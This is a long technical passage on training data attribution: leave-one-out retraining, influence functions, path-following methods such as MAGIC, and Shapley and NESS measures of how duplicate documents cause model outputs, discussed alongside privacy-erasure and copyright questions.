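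About 32% of the ImageNet pictures scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random selection lowered it by 2.6, so the memorised pictures were more useful than average. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test pictures whose correct labelling depended heavily on particular memorised examples, in 1,298 cases on only one. These examples are clear but-for causes, and they show that a single item can matter even in a large dataset.

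*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) later found the same pattern. Researchers trained 100 models on random subsets of 40,000 examples and scored the examples containing a digit that was rare in the data. The scores, which here measured the change in the model's error, averaged 2.41 but went as high as 80.38. An average can therefore hide a few examples with very large effects.

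### From pictures to documents

Zhang and colleagues applied the score to language models and called it counterfactual memorisation. They compared how many of a document's tokens models predicted correctly after training with and without that document. For each of three collections of about two million documents, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents.

Unusual text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and documents in several languages, scored highest. News reports of specific events often scored in the middle, and text written from a template scored low. One announcement in capitals scored 0.65, while two near-identical notices about stock options scored less than 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, scores tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

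Zhang and colleagues regard it as a strength that the leave-one-out comparison ignores frequently repeated text. A model can reproduce the fact that Paris is in France because countless documents mention it, so no single writer has much reason to object. Earlier measures of memorisation mostly picked out such text. The leave-one-out comparison finds the rare details that a model could have got from only one place, which are often the ones that matter for privacy.

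They also measured each document's effect on the model's predictions about other texts. For most of those texts, no single training document had more than a tiny effect. Where they found a strong effect, the training document and the other text were usually almost identical or reported the same event.

These models were small, with about 112 million parameters, and they went through their training data 60 times. Developers usually train large models on most of their data far fewer times, so single documents probably affect those models less. Cost is the main obstacle to checking this. *TRAP* (2026) proves that two models trained on complementary halves of the data give an estimate that is correct on average. But the estimate from a single pair is noisy, so the result for one letter could easily be wrong.

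### Attribution decay

MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the most ambitious use of the but-for test so far, Zheng Dai and David Gifford's study of diffusion models, the dominant type of image generator. They found that the more data a model trains on, the less any single training example affects a particular output, an effect they call attribution decay.

Dai and Gifford avoided retraining a model for every image by building a diffusion ensemble, a generator made of many smaller parts, each trained on a different slice of the data. To find out what it would produce without a certain portrait, they switch off every part trained on that portrait. If two of ten parts were trained on it, the picture would come from the other eight, which cannot have learned anything from it. The ensembles produced images about as good as those of 24 conventional models trained on the same data,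 although they did poorly when there was little data.

For each generated image, the researchers made every alternative version they could get by removing one piece of training data. They call the distance between the original and the most different alternative the counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no single piece of data mattered much to that image.

They trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including photographs of faces and works of art. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. For example, if the radius were proportional to one over the square root of the number of images, it would be 25 times smaller with 160,000 images than with 256. The pattern held whether they compared images pixel by pixel or by meaning.

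One possible objection is that switching off a part also removes what it learned from other images. Dai and Gifford still found the decay in a small-scale test using ordinary retraining, with 1,282 separately trained models. It also remained when they kept the removed fraction of the data constant, so the decay doesn't occur simply because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset.

At large enough scales, Dai and Gifford could often remove every image by one artist, or every photograph of one person, without changing the generated picture. Dai concludes that it makes little sense to attribute an output to data whose removal does not affect it. Gifford thinks the finding is relevant to whether a model's outputs are derivative works in copyright law, and suggests that companies redesign their models so they can show that the outputs do not depend on any one person's work.

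The experimental finding looks solid for these models. The conclusion about responsibility is less secure, because the same reasoning would imply that neither of the fires that burned down the house was responsible. The generated picture still depends on the training data as a whole, even if it does not depend on any one piece. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by MIT, instead thinks that attribution will fail for the models people care about, and that courts will need other ways to decide whether copying took place.

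The result for a whole artist also depends on the artist's share of the data. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) studies the removal of entire groups, such as all the pictures in one style. It uses a model retrained without the group as its standard, and points out that the effects of single pictures do not add up to the effect of the group, because the pictures interact during training. Removing a whole style may therefore change the model a great deal even if removing any one of its pictures would not.

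Retraining the model for every group takes a lot of computation, so Murata and colleagues approximate it with machine unlearning, which was about 100 times faster in one of their experiments. This approximation is reasonable for finding out which style contributed most to a picture, but using it to check whether the unlearning had worked would be circular.

### Does the decay extend to language models?

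According to MIT, it is not yet known whether attribution decay holds for large language models. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence. It compares pairs of language models that were identical except that one of each pair was also trained on inserted texts, such as invented biographies and passages from books. Each text was inserted between zero and 256 times. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted texts less well than models trained on 100 billion. A password that appears once is therefore better protected in a larger body of text. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

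Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test whether an attacker could tell which examples a model had trained on. The attack compares models trained on an example with models trained without it, so it depends on the same difference that the leave-one-out effect measures. They scored the attack by how often it would rank a training example above one the model had not trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models that went through their data once, as is common in large training runs, the score was always below 0.7.

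A single text therefore usually has little effect on a language model, and even less as the training data grows. But these results are about typical texts, and a few unusual ones could still have large effects, as the long-tail theory would predict.

### Outputs that could not exist without a work

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a but-for test for copyright, under which an output infringes on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. Courts now ask whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work. Liang and Lu intend their test to complement the existing rules, not replace them.

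They represent each work as a point in space, so that similar works lie close together. A generator g takes a collection of works C and returns everything it can produce from them. It must satisfy three conditions:

- it can reproduce every work in C;
- adding works never reduces what it can produce;
- running it on its own outputs produces nothing new.

An output x infringes on a work c if x is in g(C), the set of outputs a model trained on the works C could produce, but not in g(C∖{c}), the set it could produce if trained without c. Outputs that infringe on no work are permissible. This rule differs slightly from the leave-one-out effect because it concerns whether a model *could* produce an output rather than how likely it is to do so. A real model has at least a tiny probability of producing almost anything, so anyone applying the rule would have to choose a cut-off probability.

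In Liang and Lu's simplest example, the generator can produce any blend of existing works (the set of all such blends is their convex hull). On a line, this means every point from the lowest work to the highest. Suppose there are five works, at 0, 1, 2, 2.99 and 3, where the position might represent how abstract a picture is.

| Works removed | What the generator can still produce | What it loses |
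|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 3 | Nothing |
| 3 | 0 to 2.99 | Everything above 2.99 |
| 2.99 | 0 to 3 | Nothing |
| 2.99 and 3 | 0 to 2 | Everything above 2 |

The artist who made the work at 3 can claim only the outputs above 2.99, a strip 0.01 wide. The artist who made the work at 2.99 can claim nothing, because the generator can blend the works at 2 and 3 to reach any output that the work at 2.99 made possible. The rule would therefore permit even an exact copy of the work at 2.99. Yet if the two artists claim together, they can claim everything above 2, which is 100 times as much as they could claim separately.

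Liang and Lu prove that a group's claim is always at least as large as its members' separate claims combined, and can be larger. They mention class actions, in which many people sue together, and suggest that a group of artists might get a higher licence fee than its members could individually.

The example also shows how an artist could lose a claim. Suppose the work at 2.99 did not exist at first, so the artist at 3 could claim everything above 2. Someone then uses the generator to make an infringing picture at 2.99 and posts it online, and it enters the next training set. The artist can now claim only what lies above 2.99. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the collection always makes more outputs permissible. This is a serious weakness in their rule, because infringement would help make later infringement lawful. They acknowledge that if generated works flood the market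 before a rule like theirs takes effect, few artists will be able to show that a model depended on their work.

### Light tails and heavy tails

Liang and Lu also worked out how the share of possible outputs that are permissible changes as the number of works grows. They assume that new works come at random from a fixed distribution.

If the distribution has light tails, as the bell curve does, so that extreme works are very rare, the share of permissible outputs approaches 100%. With many works, the most extreme one is only slightly further out, relative to the whole range, than the next, so the generator can still produce almost every output without it. The theorem requires that new works can extend the range in every direction, that the generator can blend any outputs it can produce, and that shrinking the collection slightly only slightly changes those outputs.

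With heavy tails, extreme works remain common enough to matter. Liang and Lu use the Pareto distribution, which is often used to model bestsellers and other "superstar" successes. In one version, there is a 50% chance that the most extreme work lies at least twice as far out as the next, however many works there are. Nothing else can replace such a work, so the share of permissible outputs does not settle at 100%.

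This could reconcile attribution decay with the long-tail theory. In a crowded style, each work soon becomes replaceable, while a highly original one may remain necessary however much data the model has. Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction may be closer to the first case and avant-garde art to the second. But the theorem does not show which kinds of art have which tails. It also counts all possible outputs equally, whereas users may mostly ask for outputs that resemble a few famous works.

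The theorem covers the removal of a single work. Liang and Lu conjecture that it also holds for groups up to some fixed size, because any such group becomes negligible as the collection grows. Whether it holds for groups that grow along with the collection is an open question.

### When copies stay in the data

A developer accused of infringing the copyright in an artist's picture might use retraining as a defence. In American law, the person suing must prove copying, and someone who made a similar work independently has not infringed. The developer could remove the picture, retrain the model, show that it still produces the disputed output, and argue that the picture therefore did not cause the output.

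Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". Other copies of the picture, or works based on it, may still be in the training data, so the new model may still have learned from the artist's work. It is very hard to be sure that no such copies or works remain. Bogen and colleagues think an artist who shows that the output did change has a somewhat better argument, but they consider it flawed too, because retraining on identical data can also change a model's outputs.

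Experiments with language models suggest that leftover copies are a common problem. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages.

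They then searched the original data for text similar to a random selection of these passages and found near-duplicates every time. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model could still complete about 1% of the passages. Many of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports a later replication in which a model completed 74.4% of test passages that it had never seen word for word.

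Near-duplicates also distort the leave-one-out score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 language models on random selections of question-and-answer pairs. Some pairs were unique, while others came in five versions that differed by a single token. A pair's effect on the model's prediction of that same pair averaged 1.41 for unique pairs and 0.50 for pairs with near-duplicates. Yet the models' answers to the questions were about five times as close to the original text for pairs with near-duplicates as for unique pairs.

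So the text that the model reproduced best had the lowest scores. A strict leave-one-out test would probably have given even lower scores, because the other four versions would always have been present. In this study, each version had a 50% chance of being left out, so the other four were all missing about one time in 16.

A defender of the but-for test can reply that researchers should remove all the copies together. This would fix the score, but only if they can find the copies and agree on what counts as one. Even then, retraining shows what would have happened if a file had not been in the dataset, while an artist who complains of copying may care about what would have happened if the work, and therefore its pirated copies and imitations, had never existed. The two scenarios give the same answer for a work that nobody has copied, but they can give opposite answers for a famous one.

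### Judging the patient, the news story and the illustrator

The but-for test suits the patient's letter in Case A better than the other cases because the letter appears only once, so no copies can hide its effect. The developer could measure how likely the model is to give the diagnosis after the patient's name, with and without the letter in the training data. The result is hard to predict because the letter contains rare details, which tend to score high, but a large model would probably be trained on it only once among trillions of tokens. If the effect on every relevant output turned out to be negligible, supporters of this view would say that there was nothing to erase from the model. That might not satisfy a patient who objects to any use of the letter.

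In Case B, no single copy of the news story has an influence under the but-for test, although the model may have memorized the story. A finding that one article made no difference is therefore almost useless to a person who wants the story removed. The test gives a sensible answer only when applied to the whole set of copies. Even then, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who deletes only exact copies will leave much of the story in the model.

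Removing the illustrator's 200 pictures in Case C could produce a similar result for a different reason. If the model would have learned the same style from other people's independent works, it is more reasonable to say that it did not need the illustrator's. The leave-one-out effect may be close to zero either way, so it is not enough to tell whether the remaining data are copies of the removed work or independent of it. For an illustrator with a common style, Dai and Gifford's results suggest that removing all 200 pictures might well change nothing. Removal is more likely to have an effect if the style is highly unusual, or if users type the illustrator's name into their prompts and only those 200 pictures are labelled with it.

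## Influence functions as estimates of what leaving data out would do

Because leave-one-out retraining takes so much computation, researchers have looked for ways to predict its result from the model they already have. The best known is the influence function, a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s. It estimates how the parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly less, then extrapolates from that shift to removing the example entirely.

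### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z, meaning the model's error on it when the parameters are θ. Let J(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that make this average as small as possible. In their derivation, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, take a small amount of weight, ε, away from z. Training then has to minimise

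J(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so ε = 0 gives the original problem and ε = 1/n removes z completely.

At the lowest point of a smooth valley, the ground is level. The new best parameters, θ(ε), are therefore at a point where the gradient (the slope in every direction, written ∇) is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now increase ε slightly from zero. The first term changes by H times the movement of the parameters, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the valley curves in each direction. The second term changes by ε∇L(z, θ*). The two changes must cancel out, so the parameters move by H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*) for each unit of ε. If they keep moving at that rate until ε reaches 1/n, then

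change in parameters on removing z ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) points in the direction that increases the error on z fastest, and the parameters tend to move that way when z is removed from the training data. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, adjusts this movement for the curvature of the average training loss, so the parameters move little in directions where the loss curves sharply and far in directions where it is nearly flat. The factor 1/n is the weight z had in that average.

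Multiplying this change by the gradient of one output estimates the effect on that output. For a patient's letter, the output could be the loss on a sentence that states the diagnosis. A positive result would mean the model would predict the sentence less well without the letter.

### A worked example

Take a model with a single parameter θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10. If the loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ, the best value of θ is the mean, 5. Here is the influence function's prediction for removing the 10:

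- the gradient of the loss on 10 is 5 − 10 = −5;
- the Hessian is 1, because the slope of the average loss rises by 1 for each unit of θ;
- the predicted change is (1/5) × 1 × (−5) = −1.

The formula therefore predicts that the mean will move from 5 to 4. It really moves to 15/4 = 3.75.

The predicted direction is right, but the predicted move is a fifth too small. Removing the 10 also removes a fifth of the curvature, which lets the mean move further, but the formula still uses the curvature from all five numbers. The error is smaller for a smaller change. If the 10 keeps half its weight, the formula predicts 4.5 and the true value is 4.44. The error also shrinks as the data grow, and with 1,000 numbers the predicted move would be only 0.1% too small. A related formula, the Newton step, uses the curvature of the remaining data and gives the exact answer here. Some methods of certified removal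 rely on it.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the average loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction and has one lowest point. It also assumes that training has reached that point, and that removing the example is a small enough change for a straight line to approximate its effect well. Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, meets the first two conditions if its training includes a standard penalty on large parameters. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions predicted the results of retraining well for such models.

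Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Their training loss often has many equally low minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting values. The loss may also be completely flat in some directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that the Hessian may then have no inverse and the best parameters are no longer unique. Developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum. Writing down the Hessian is also impractical, since for GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, it would have about 15 quadrillion entries.

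Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions into machine learning in 2017 with workarounds for these problems. They approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient without computing the inverse. They also added a small constant, called damping, to the curvature so that an inverse would exist. Researchers then used the method to explain predictions and find mislabelled examples.

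A later paper, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on the training settings and the choice of test example. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments and the procedures used to check the estimates, since estimates can look wrong because of a fault in the check rather than in the formula.

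### A different question from retraining

Bae and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch. They trained a network, retrained it 20 times with a different random example missing each time, and split the gap between estimate and retraining into five parts. The straight-line approximation and the approximate arithmetic accounted for little of it. Most came from three differences between what the formula describes and what retraining does:

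- the formula starts from the finished model, while retraining starts again from the beginning;
- damping keeps the parameters close to where they were;
- the original training had stopped early, so some of the change reflected further training and had nothing to do with the missing example.

They then defined the quantity the formula does estimate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one makes the finished model worse on the chosen example while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

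| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, the low correlations are rough estimates, but the contrast with the last column is too large to be chance. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of leaving data out. The PBRF may work just as well for finding mislabelled examples, but it describes a model that was trained on the letter and keeps most of its other predictions. That makes it a poor substitute for the but-for test, which concerns a model trained without the letter.

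### Methods that follow the training path

Other methods use the training run as well as its end point. TracIn compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the output at successive steps of training, and adds up the results. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the example at that step improved the output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that duplicates get identical scores under leave-one-out retraining and influence functions, but need not under TracIn. TracIn is therefore closer to measuring what an example did during training than what would have happened without it.

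Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, returned to the but-for question. They fix every random choice in training, so that the same data always produce the same model. They then work backwards from an output through every training step to calculate exactly how fast the output would respond to a change in each example's weight. The method does not need a convex loss or a finished training run. The result is still a straight-line estimate, and the training has to be "smooth", meaning that a slight change in the examples' weights only slightly changes the rate of response. Many standard training routines are not smooth, but researchers can often adapt them.

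The main drawback is that each output needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. That pass took 15 minutes for a small image classifier, but for a very large language model, analyzing one output could cost more money than training the model did. A method called SOURCE needs less computation because it divides the training run into a few segments and approximates what happened in each.

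### How recent methods score against retraining

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain without each one, and check how well the method ranked the retrained models by output value. A score of 1 means the whole ranking was correct, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) then introduced an open-source version and tested four methods on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models.

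| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Approximates training in a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, got similar results for MAGIC, which scored above 0.99 for a small language model and 0.91 for an image classifier. They also tried to reduce the computation by sharing 50 or 100 backward passes among 500 outputs, but the better of their two methods on this measure then scored only 0.27 to 0.55.

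Low scores do not always mean that a method is poor. No method can use the data to predict the chance differences between training runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how these differences lower the measured correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R).

Here R is the number of retrained models averaged for each subset, and λ is the variation due to chance divided by the variation due to the choice of data. For an image classifier, they found a typical λ of 3.43, so a perfect method would score only about 0.48 against single retrained models and 0.77 against averages of five. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, so chance mattered much less. When Vary and colleagues averaged EK-FAC's estimates over ten GPT-2 models and compared them with averages of five retrained ones, EK-FAC scored 0.464.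 This is well above the 0.257 that Quirke and colleagues measured, partly because EK-FAC is better at predicting how models behave on average than how a single model does.

All these language-model tests removed data from fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that starts from an existing model. They are weak evidence about the effect of a letter that a model saw once among trillions of tokens in its main training. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes retraining from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 texts that its method ranked highest, but only for four generated samples.

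For diffusion models, researchers have mostly tested whether a method can find the most important data. Murata and colleagues trained an image generator on ten kinds of picture, such as cats and ships, and retrained it without each kind in turn. They checked how often each method picked the kind whose removal had mattered most to a generated image. Their own method, which uses unlearning, was right 72.7% of the time. DAS and D-TRAK, two adaptations of influence functions to diffusion models, were right 71.6% and 60.9% of the time. An older method, TRAK, was right 11.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Choosing the kind that looked most like the generated image was right 66.2% of the time. With 16 artistic styles, the accuracy of Murata and colleagues' method fell to 45.6%.

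Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, work in the opposite direction. They make the model unlearn a generated image and rank the training pictures by how much worse it then handles them. To test the ranking, they removed the top 2% of training pictures for each of 20 generated images, retrained from scratch, and generated the images again from the same random starting points. They scored how reliably these removals changed the images more than random removals did, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.897, 0.843 and 0.757 on three datasets, and the best influence-function method scored 0.786, 0.762 and 0.715. Removing 40% of the data at random left the images very similar, which fits Dai and Gifford's finding that most single examples have little effect. Because the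 experiment removed the top pictures for all 20 images at once, it cannot show how much each image depended on its own 2%.

### Why the scores add up and miss joint effects

An influence function is a linear approximation around the existing model, so the effect it predicts for removing a group of data is the sum of the effects it predicts for removing each member. Quirke and colleagues state that all the methods in their library, including MAGIC, assume this.

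In the five-number example, the 5 equals the mean, so its gradient and predicted effect are both zero. That prediction is correct if only the 5 is removed, since the mean stays at 5. If the 10 is removed as well, the formula adds 0 and −1 and wrongly predicts a mean of 4. The true mean of the remaining 2, 4 and 4 is 3.33. Once the 10 is gone, removing the 5 does lower the mean.

With copies of a news story, the error can be total. Suppose there are two copies with weights a and b between 0 and 1, and the model's knowledge of the story is

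v = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

With both copies at full weight, v is 1. Reducing the weight of a slightly doesn't change v, because b still supplies the whole story, and the same is true of reducing b. Each copy therefore has an influence of zero, and the two scores add up to zero, although retraining without both copies would take v from 1 to 0. The but-for test has the same trouble with merging fires when applied to each fire separately, but first-order estimates miss the effect even when both fires are considered together.

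More accurate scores for single items would not solve this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data in which the model succeeds only if it has group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. In a case like the hazardous technique, groups 1 and 2 might both explain the first half of the method, and groups 3 and 4 the second half. The model loses the ability if groups 1 and 2 are removed, or 3 and 4, but keeps it if 1 and 3 are removed, or 2 and 4. If each group had a fixed score, the scores would have to add up to 1 for each pair whose removal destroys the ability and 0 for each pair whose removal does not. The first two removals would then require the four scores to total 2, and the last two would require them to total 0, so no set of fixed scores can fit all four results.

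Experiments also show that the straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as more data is removed. For Chen and colleagues' image classifier, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, and Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rose sharply with the share removed. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore judges group estimates against the full, curved version of the PBRF. The small language model's score stayed above 0.99 at 5%, but this is limited reassurance because random removals hardly ever include every copy of a repeated text. Only about one in 10,000 random draws of 1% of the data will contain both copies of a story that appears twice. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which changes one property of a language model's training text at a time, finds that redundant text makes attribution less accurate.

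Summed scores can still be useful for choosing what to remove. Quirke and colleagues took a seven-billion-parameter model whose original training data had been heavily filtered, fine-tuned it on text related to biological weapons, and used MAGIC to score every token. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The ranking clearly found text that mattered, but a higher loss doesn't show that the model had lost the ability, and the developer could not have worked out from the scores alone how much text to remove.

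### Influence scores as evidence

Suppose a patient complains that a chatbot revealed a diagnosis, and an expert offers an influence score as proof that a letter in the training data caused it. Under the but-for test, the court would need to know whether *this* model would have given the diagnosis without the letter. Most methods estimate how newly trained models would behave on average, but Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to estimate the effect on one particular model. Its accuracy makes it the strongest candidate for this kind of evidence. A large MAGIC score for a unique letter would be good evidence that the letter made a difference, if the training run was like those on which MAGIC was tested.

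The patient could rarely produce that evidence alone, because MAGIC needs the training data and a way to repeat the run exactly. Quirke and colleagues note that when a developer publishes only the finished parameters, as with the Llama and Qwen models, outsiders can use path-following methods only on their own fine-tuning. A regulator, too, would need the developer's records. If the original training was not smooth, the expert might have to analyse an altered version of it.

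With methods that need less computation, a court would have to be careful about what a score means. A good datamodeling score shows that a method usually puts removals in the right order, which is weaker than showing that one document changed one answer. The size of the estimate can also be badly wrong. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the older methods' predictions to plot them beside the true values. Two experts using different methods might also name different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found low agreement between methods that rely on gradients, on a model's internal states and on similarity of wording. In Serrà and colleagues' tests, the training pictures that any two methods ranked highest rarely overlapped by more than 35%.

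It is safer to use these scores to narrow the search. An expert could use them to pick a few documents out of millions, retrain without those documents where that is affordable, and offer the retraining result as the evidence. A low score is harder to use. A near-zero score from an accurate method would support a developer's claim that a unique letter made no difference, but a low score for one copy of the news story would prove no more than retraining without that copy would.

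## The view that every contributor counts, even when others would have sufficed

One copy of a news story may have helped a model learn the story even if that copy's influence score is near zero. Under the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Each duplicate in the training data can therefore be a cause even if the other copies would have been enough, much as each of two merging fires can be a cause of the damage.

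### Five copies of one sentence

Suppose a language model recites a certain sentence if its training data contained at least three copies of it, and the data contained five. If n is the number of copies, then

v(n) = 1 (the model recites the sentence) if n ≥ 3, and 0 otherwise.

Removing one copy leaves four, and the model still reproduces the sentence, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − 1 = 0. Removing any two copies also changes nothing.

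Every copy passes the NESS test. Given the rest of the training, copies 1, 2 and 3 together are sufficient for the recitation, but copies 2 and 3 without copy 1 are not. Copy 1 is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to each of the others.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, is one way to divide credit among the five copies. If we add the copies one at a time in a random order and credit each with the change it makes, the third one added gets all the credit, because that is when the model starts reciting. Each copy is equally likely to come third, so each has a Shapley value of one fifth.

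Suppose that five website owners hold one copy each and all ask the developer to erase theirs. A developer who uses the but-for test will tell each owner that their copy has no influence. If two copies then drop out of the data for some other reason, removing any one of the remaining three would stop the recitation, so each now passes the but-for test. The developer would have to tell those three owners that their copies do have influence, although nothing about the copies had changed.

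If a developer deletes copies as requests come in, the first two deletions have no effect and the third does, even though the requests are identical except for their order.

### Does it follow that no copy is responsible?

Dai does not attribute an output to data whose removal leaves it unchanged. By that rule, the model's sentence could not be attributed to any of the five copies, just as the burned house could not be attributed to either fire. Courts reject this reasoning for fires because something burned the house down and the two fires were the only candidates. The model likewise learned its sentence from something, and since that was not the rest of the web, it was the five copies.

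Defenders of the but-for test can fairly reply that an erasure request is about the future. A court in a fire case decides who should pay for a past loss, while a developer who receives a request must decide whether to delete something. If the deletion would change nothing, the person asking gains nothing from it. Defenders also don't have to say that the recitation had no cause. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, any three of the five copies are together a cause, because removing all three would stop the recitation and removing fewer would not. Each copy is only part of a cause, so defenders can accept that the copies are jointly responsible and still deny that any one of them is.

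This reply is right about what a single deletion would achieve, but it does not justify refusing the requests one at a time. The developer would then refuse all five, and the model would go on reciting the sentence, although granting any three would have stopped it. The developer also differs from the two people who lit fires. Each of them could point to the other's fire, but the developer chose to train on all five copies. If one person had lit both fires, that person's conduct would have been a but-for cause of the loss. Likewise, the model would not recite the sentence if the developer had used none of the copies.

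### Measuring each contributor's share

The NESS test gives only a yes or a no. Several measures give each contributor a number, but not all of them follow the test.

*Data Shapley*, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, applies Shapley's idea to training data. The value of an item i is

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(the items before i, and i) − v(the items before i)],

where v(S) is a score for a model trained only on the set S. Ghorbani and Zou used the model's overall performance as the score, but it could equally be the probability of one output. Exact calculation needs a model for every subset of the data. Five copies have 32 subsets, and 50 copies have more than a thousand trillion, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

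A *datamodel*, proposed by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2022, is a simple formula that predicts one output of a model from the list of items in its training data. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a weight to each item, so that the sum of the weights of the items present best predicts the output. Suppose each of the five copies has a 50% chance of being in a subset. A copy makes a difference when exactly two of the other four are present, which has a probability of 6/16, so its weight is 0.375. If each copy has a 95% chance of inclusion, the weight falls to about 0.014, because two of the other four are rarely missing. As the chance approaches 100%, the weight approaches the leave-one-out effect of zero. The average weight over all chances from 0% to 100% is exactly 0.2, the Shapley value.

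The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees built their measure on NESS itself in *Degrees of Causation* (2009). In outline, they count the sufficient sets in which a person's act is a necessary element, then divide that count by the sum of everyone's counts. The five copies are interchangeable, so each again gets one fifth.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility, which measures how responsible a fact is for a result. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on that fact. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies it to an election won by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree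 of 1/6. With five copies of the sentence, two would have to be removed before a third became decisive, so each copy has a degree of 1/3.

| Copies in the data | Leave-one-out effect of each | Each a cause under NESS? | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | No recitation | 0 | No recitation |

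The graded measures also change as copies disappear, but they rise gradually, while the leave-one-out effect jumps from 0 to 1.

Only Braham and van Hees's measure follows the NESS test by design. Data Shapley counts the same copies as the test if the result is all-or-nothing and adding data never makes it less likely. A copy then has a positive value exactly when some selection of the data produces the result with that copy and not without it. If an item helps in some combinations and hurts in others, its effects can cancel out, leaving it with a value of zero even though it passes the NESS test. Datamodel weights can be zero for the same reason. Their size also depends on how much data the researchers leave out, and the usual fitting method sets many small weights to exactly zero.

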